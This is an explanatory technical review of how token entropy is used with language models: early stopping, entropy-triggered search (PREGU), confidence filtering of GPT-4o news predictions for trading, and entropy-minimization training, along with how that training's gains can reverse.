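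Even a perfect result would show less than it seems to, because stopping early does no harm when further reasoning would not have changed the answer, right or wrong. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B apparently stopped early on eight questions and got seven of them right. The eighth was still wrong after all four rounds, so stopping early did not lower the score. A confident error that persists through every round therefore never counts against the rule. The rule only requires entropy to identify questions on which the model's answer would no longer change, and mean token entropy seems to do that fairly well in these models.

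### Extra effort where entropy is high

Da Luz, Brandão and colleagues instead use high entropy as a trigger in *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026). Their method, PREGU, builds on an earlier one called Soft Reasoning, which makes small random changes to the list of numbers that represents the first token of a reply. Soft Reasoning lets the model continue from each altered version and searches for the changes that lead to the best reply. The model itself judges which reply is correct, and a second score measures how coherent the text is.

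Soft Reasoning always starts its search at the beginning of the reply. PREGU has the model start five chains of reasoning and interrupts each at the first token whose entropy reaches 3 bits, calculated over the 50 most probable tokens. It then runs the Soft Reasoning search from each of those points and returns the answer with the highest score. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

| Test | Llama-3-8B: Soft Reasoning | Llama-3-8B: PREGU | Mistral 7B: Soft Reasoning | Mistral 7B: PREGU |
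| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.4% | 82.6% | 61.4% | 66.0% |
| GSM-Hard (a harder version) | 28.2% | 35.2% | 25.8% | 32.7% |
| SVAMP (reworded arithmetic) | 88.2% | 87.4% | 72.2% | 74.8% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.2% | 68.6% | 66.1% | 68.1% |

The third model, Qwen2-7B, did slightly worse with PREGU on GSM8K. The gains on GSM-Hard are large compared with the variation between runs, but they may not come from entropy. PREGU searches from up to five places instead of one, and da Luz and colleagues leave measuring how much computation this takes to future work. They also did not compare PREGU with a version that interrupts the chains at random, which would show whether it matters where the chains are interrupted.

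The trigger mostly responds to words such as "For", "Given" and "Since", which open new steps, much like the forking tokens in Qwen3. The start of a step may simply be a good place to try alternatives, whether or not anything is going wrong. A choice between two tokens cannot reach 3 bits, so PREGU would not stop at the wrong method in the average-speed problem, even if the model were evenly split between that method and the right one. Da Luz and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed threshold is sensitive and that a model may be biased when it checks its own answers.

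### Trading on confident predictions

Financial markets can test a model on outcomes that nobody knows when it makes its prediction, provided it did not see them in training. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, asked GPT-4o whether news items were positive or negative for a company's share price. Allowing only two answers removed the problem of competing wordings. They measured confidence as how far the model's two probabilities were from an even split. With two options, this ranks the predictions by certainty in the same order as entropy does.

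Across 100,000 news items, a prediction counted as correct if the share price moved in the predicted direction that day. The most confident tenth of predictions were right about 64.5% of the time, while the least confident ones were right less than half the time.

They then simulated a trading strategy that buys shares after good overnight news and bets against them after bad news. The strategy ignored news below a confidence threshold, which they set each time to the level that would have worked best on the previous year's data. This removed 18% of the news on average. They compared the results by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe investment by the variability of that excess return.

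| News used | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- |
| All | 4.24 |
| High confidence only | 5.15 |
| Low confidence only | Not significantly different from zero |

Asking GPT-4o to state its confidence as a number instead, and filtering by that number, brought no improvement. GPT-4o also stated higher confidence after answering "positive" than after answering "negative". Token probabilities avoid this bias because the model computes them before it picks an answer.

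The study supports entropy as a way to rank predictions, but not as a measure of how likely they are to be right. GPT-4o's probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, but even its most confident predictions were wrong more than a third of the time. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 was still informative, which is why Chen, Didisheim and Somoza treat the measure as a ranking rather than a probability.

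The Sharpe ratios are a poor guide to what an investor could earn. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza attribute the high ratios largely to frequent trading, and find that they come mainly from bets against small companies whose shares are hard to trade. Confidence can also come from memory. When they asked GPT-4o to recall past returns without showing it any news, its confidence was higher where it remembered correctly. They compared news from before and after the model's training cutoff, and argue that memory has little effect on the news results.

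### Access to token probabilities

Each of these methods needs the model's token probabilities. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza got GPT-4o's probabilities through OpenAI's API, and they write that most private and open models supply them at no extra cost. Sharma and Chopra got the top 20 probabilities for Qwen3 from a hosted service and ran the GPT-OSS models on their own machines. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can calculate entropy over the whole vocabulary.

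GPT-4o dates from 2024, however, and a provider that returns token probabilities for one model may not return them for its successors. An engineer who plans to use token entropy has to check the provider's documentation for the exact model to see whether it returns probabilities, and for how many tokens. If it returns none, the discrete version of semantic entropy still works, but sampling several answers multiplies the cost.

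### Training on entropy alone

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, lowered entropy directly and measured the effect on accuracy. They gave models 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 coding prompts without answers. In one method, the model wrote a solution, and training adjusted its weights to reduce the token entropy along that solution. Two other methods used reinforcement learning, one rewarding solutions with low total token entropy and the other rewarding solutions to which the model assigned a high probability.

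For comparison, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter models with RLOO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning that reward correct answers. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved.

| Training | Uses correct answers | Five mathematics tests | Two coding tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| RLOO | yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| GRPO | yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
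| Direct reduction of token entropy | no | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| Reward for low token entropy | no | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Reward for high probability | no | 41.6 | 26.4 |

Other researchers found similar gains in several model families (*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, 2025). *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (ICML 2026) reports such gains with only one unlabelled problem and about ten updates. The model in that paper was new, and its developers had removed test problems from its training data, so it could not have been recalling memorised solutions.

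The method works only on some models and tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, rewarding low token entropy raised the average score on the same five mathematics tests only from 19.6 to 19.9, while RLOO raised it to 25.6. A Qwen model scored 65.9% before training and at most 66.3% after on a test of predicting an individual's values from their earlier statements. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that lowering entropy helps only if the model is already capable and tends to be correct when it is confident.

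### How sharpening can raise accuracy

A simpler reward of the same kind goes to whichever answer is most common among a model's own samples. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what this does. If the most common answer has probability p, an update pushes it towards

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the weight of a penalty for changing the model. The formula multiplies the answer's odds by e^(1/β) and leaves the proportions among the other answers alone. (A real update goes only part of the way.)

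Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three answers, A, B and C, and each round of training triples the odds of the most likely answer. Entropy and log loss are in bits.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Entropy | Log loss if A is right | Log loss if B is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
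| 2 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 5.54 |

The training and the entropy are the same whether A or B is right. If A is right, training raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 50% to 96%. If B is right, training lowers that chance from 30% to 2%, and the chance of seeing B at least once in ten attempts falls from 97% to 19%.

Across many questions, this can look like learning. Suppose all questions start with these probabilities, and the most probable answer is right on 60% of them and the second most probable on the other 40%. Accuracy on a single attempt rises from 42% before training to 59% after three rounds, but taking the most common of many samples would have given 60% before training. If the most probable answer is right on only 30% of questions and the second most probable on 70%, the same training lowers accuracy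 from 36% to 30%.

He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 base model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding high-probability solutions. On 22 of them, the model became more certain of the answer it had preferred at the start, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Sharpening of this kind doesn't explain every gain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, measured accuracy with the model always choosing its most probable token, so making a next-token distribution more focused without changing its leader would have had no effect. They sorted the answers of Qwen2.5-3B to about 500 mathematics problems by whether they were correct and whether they were in the required format:

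| | Before training | After 20 updates | After 40 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Correct, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| All correct answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, apparently because the columns for right and wrong answers were swapped. The benchmark counts only answers in the correct format, so the score rose by 28 problems in the first 20 updates even though the model solved two fewer.

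Training also made some models finish before the length limit. Qwen3-1.7B was asked for the remainder of a polynomial division. It found the answer, −13x + 3, but kept checking it until it reached the limit. After 40 updates it gave the same answer promptly. After 80 updates it added up the terms in x incorrectly and answered −5x + 3 without checking. The share of words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" in its replies to the test problems had fallen from 5.4% to 3.4%.

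Evidence also suggests that the early gains don't require lowering entropy. In the blog post *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem with the sole objective of raising its entropy. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 39.8% to 63.8% after 60 updates. If either raising or lowering entropy can produce large gains in models of this family, much of the improvement must come from something other than greater certainty, and format is an obvious candidate.

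### Gains that reverse

Zhang and colleagues found that most base models improved for about 20 updates and then got worse. With one of the three rewards they tested, which favours distributions far from uniform, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 52.4% to 58.3% on MATH-500 after 20 updates, then fell to 45.4% after 80. The instruction-trained version, which already used the right format, had little to gain and fell from 63.6% to 49.6%. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math was an exception, still improving on both MATH-500 and GSM8K after 80 updates with the same reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its extensive training in mathematics.

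The decline may also explain why Agarwal and colleagues saw such good results. They stopped each reinforcement-learning run according to its performance on a validation set. If they measured that performance with correct answers, as is usual, choosing when to stop still required some answers.

He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent the decline. They compared five rewards based on a model's own certainty or agreement, tuned each one separately and found that nearly all settings eventually failed. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The rewards failed in different ways:

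- Rewarding the probability of the whole reply made replies too short, because every extra token lowers the product.
- Rewarding low average entropy made the model repeat itself. If a 100-token solution averages 0.3 nats per token, adding 900 repetitive tokens at 0.01 nats lowers the average to 0.04.
- Rewarding the most common answer, or distributions far from uniform, led to a slower decline.

The formula for sharpening doesn't predict this collapse. If the favourite answer to each question stayed the same, accuracy would level off at the share of questions on which the favourite is right. But the model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one can change the favourite on another. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on its own majority answers, the share of those answers that were correct fell steadily before performance collapsed. When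 the researchers used the true answers to remove the wrong majority answers from training, performance stayed stable, which is good evidence that reinforced errors caused the collapse.

Training on one question can also improve answers to others. He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the solution with the highest reward was mostly wrong, yet the model began to answer two other problems correctly. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) had found a similar effect in image classifiers, where lowering entropy improved accuracy even when training left out the images the classifier already had right. In such cases the model can't be learning correct answers from the training examples. More likely, it learns to favor its leading answer more strongly in general, which helps wherever that answer is right.

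Falling entropy during training doesn't show whether a model is improving, because entropy can fall whether the model learns from correct answers or from its own majority votes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning with correct answers can keep lowering entropy until the model stops exploring. He and colleagues trained the same model once on each signal. Entropy fell faster with the majority votes, and accuracy collapsed only in that run.
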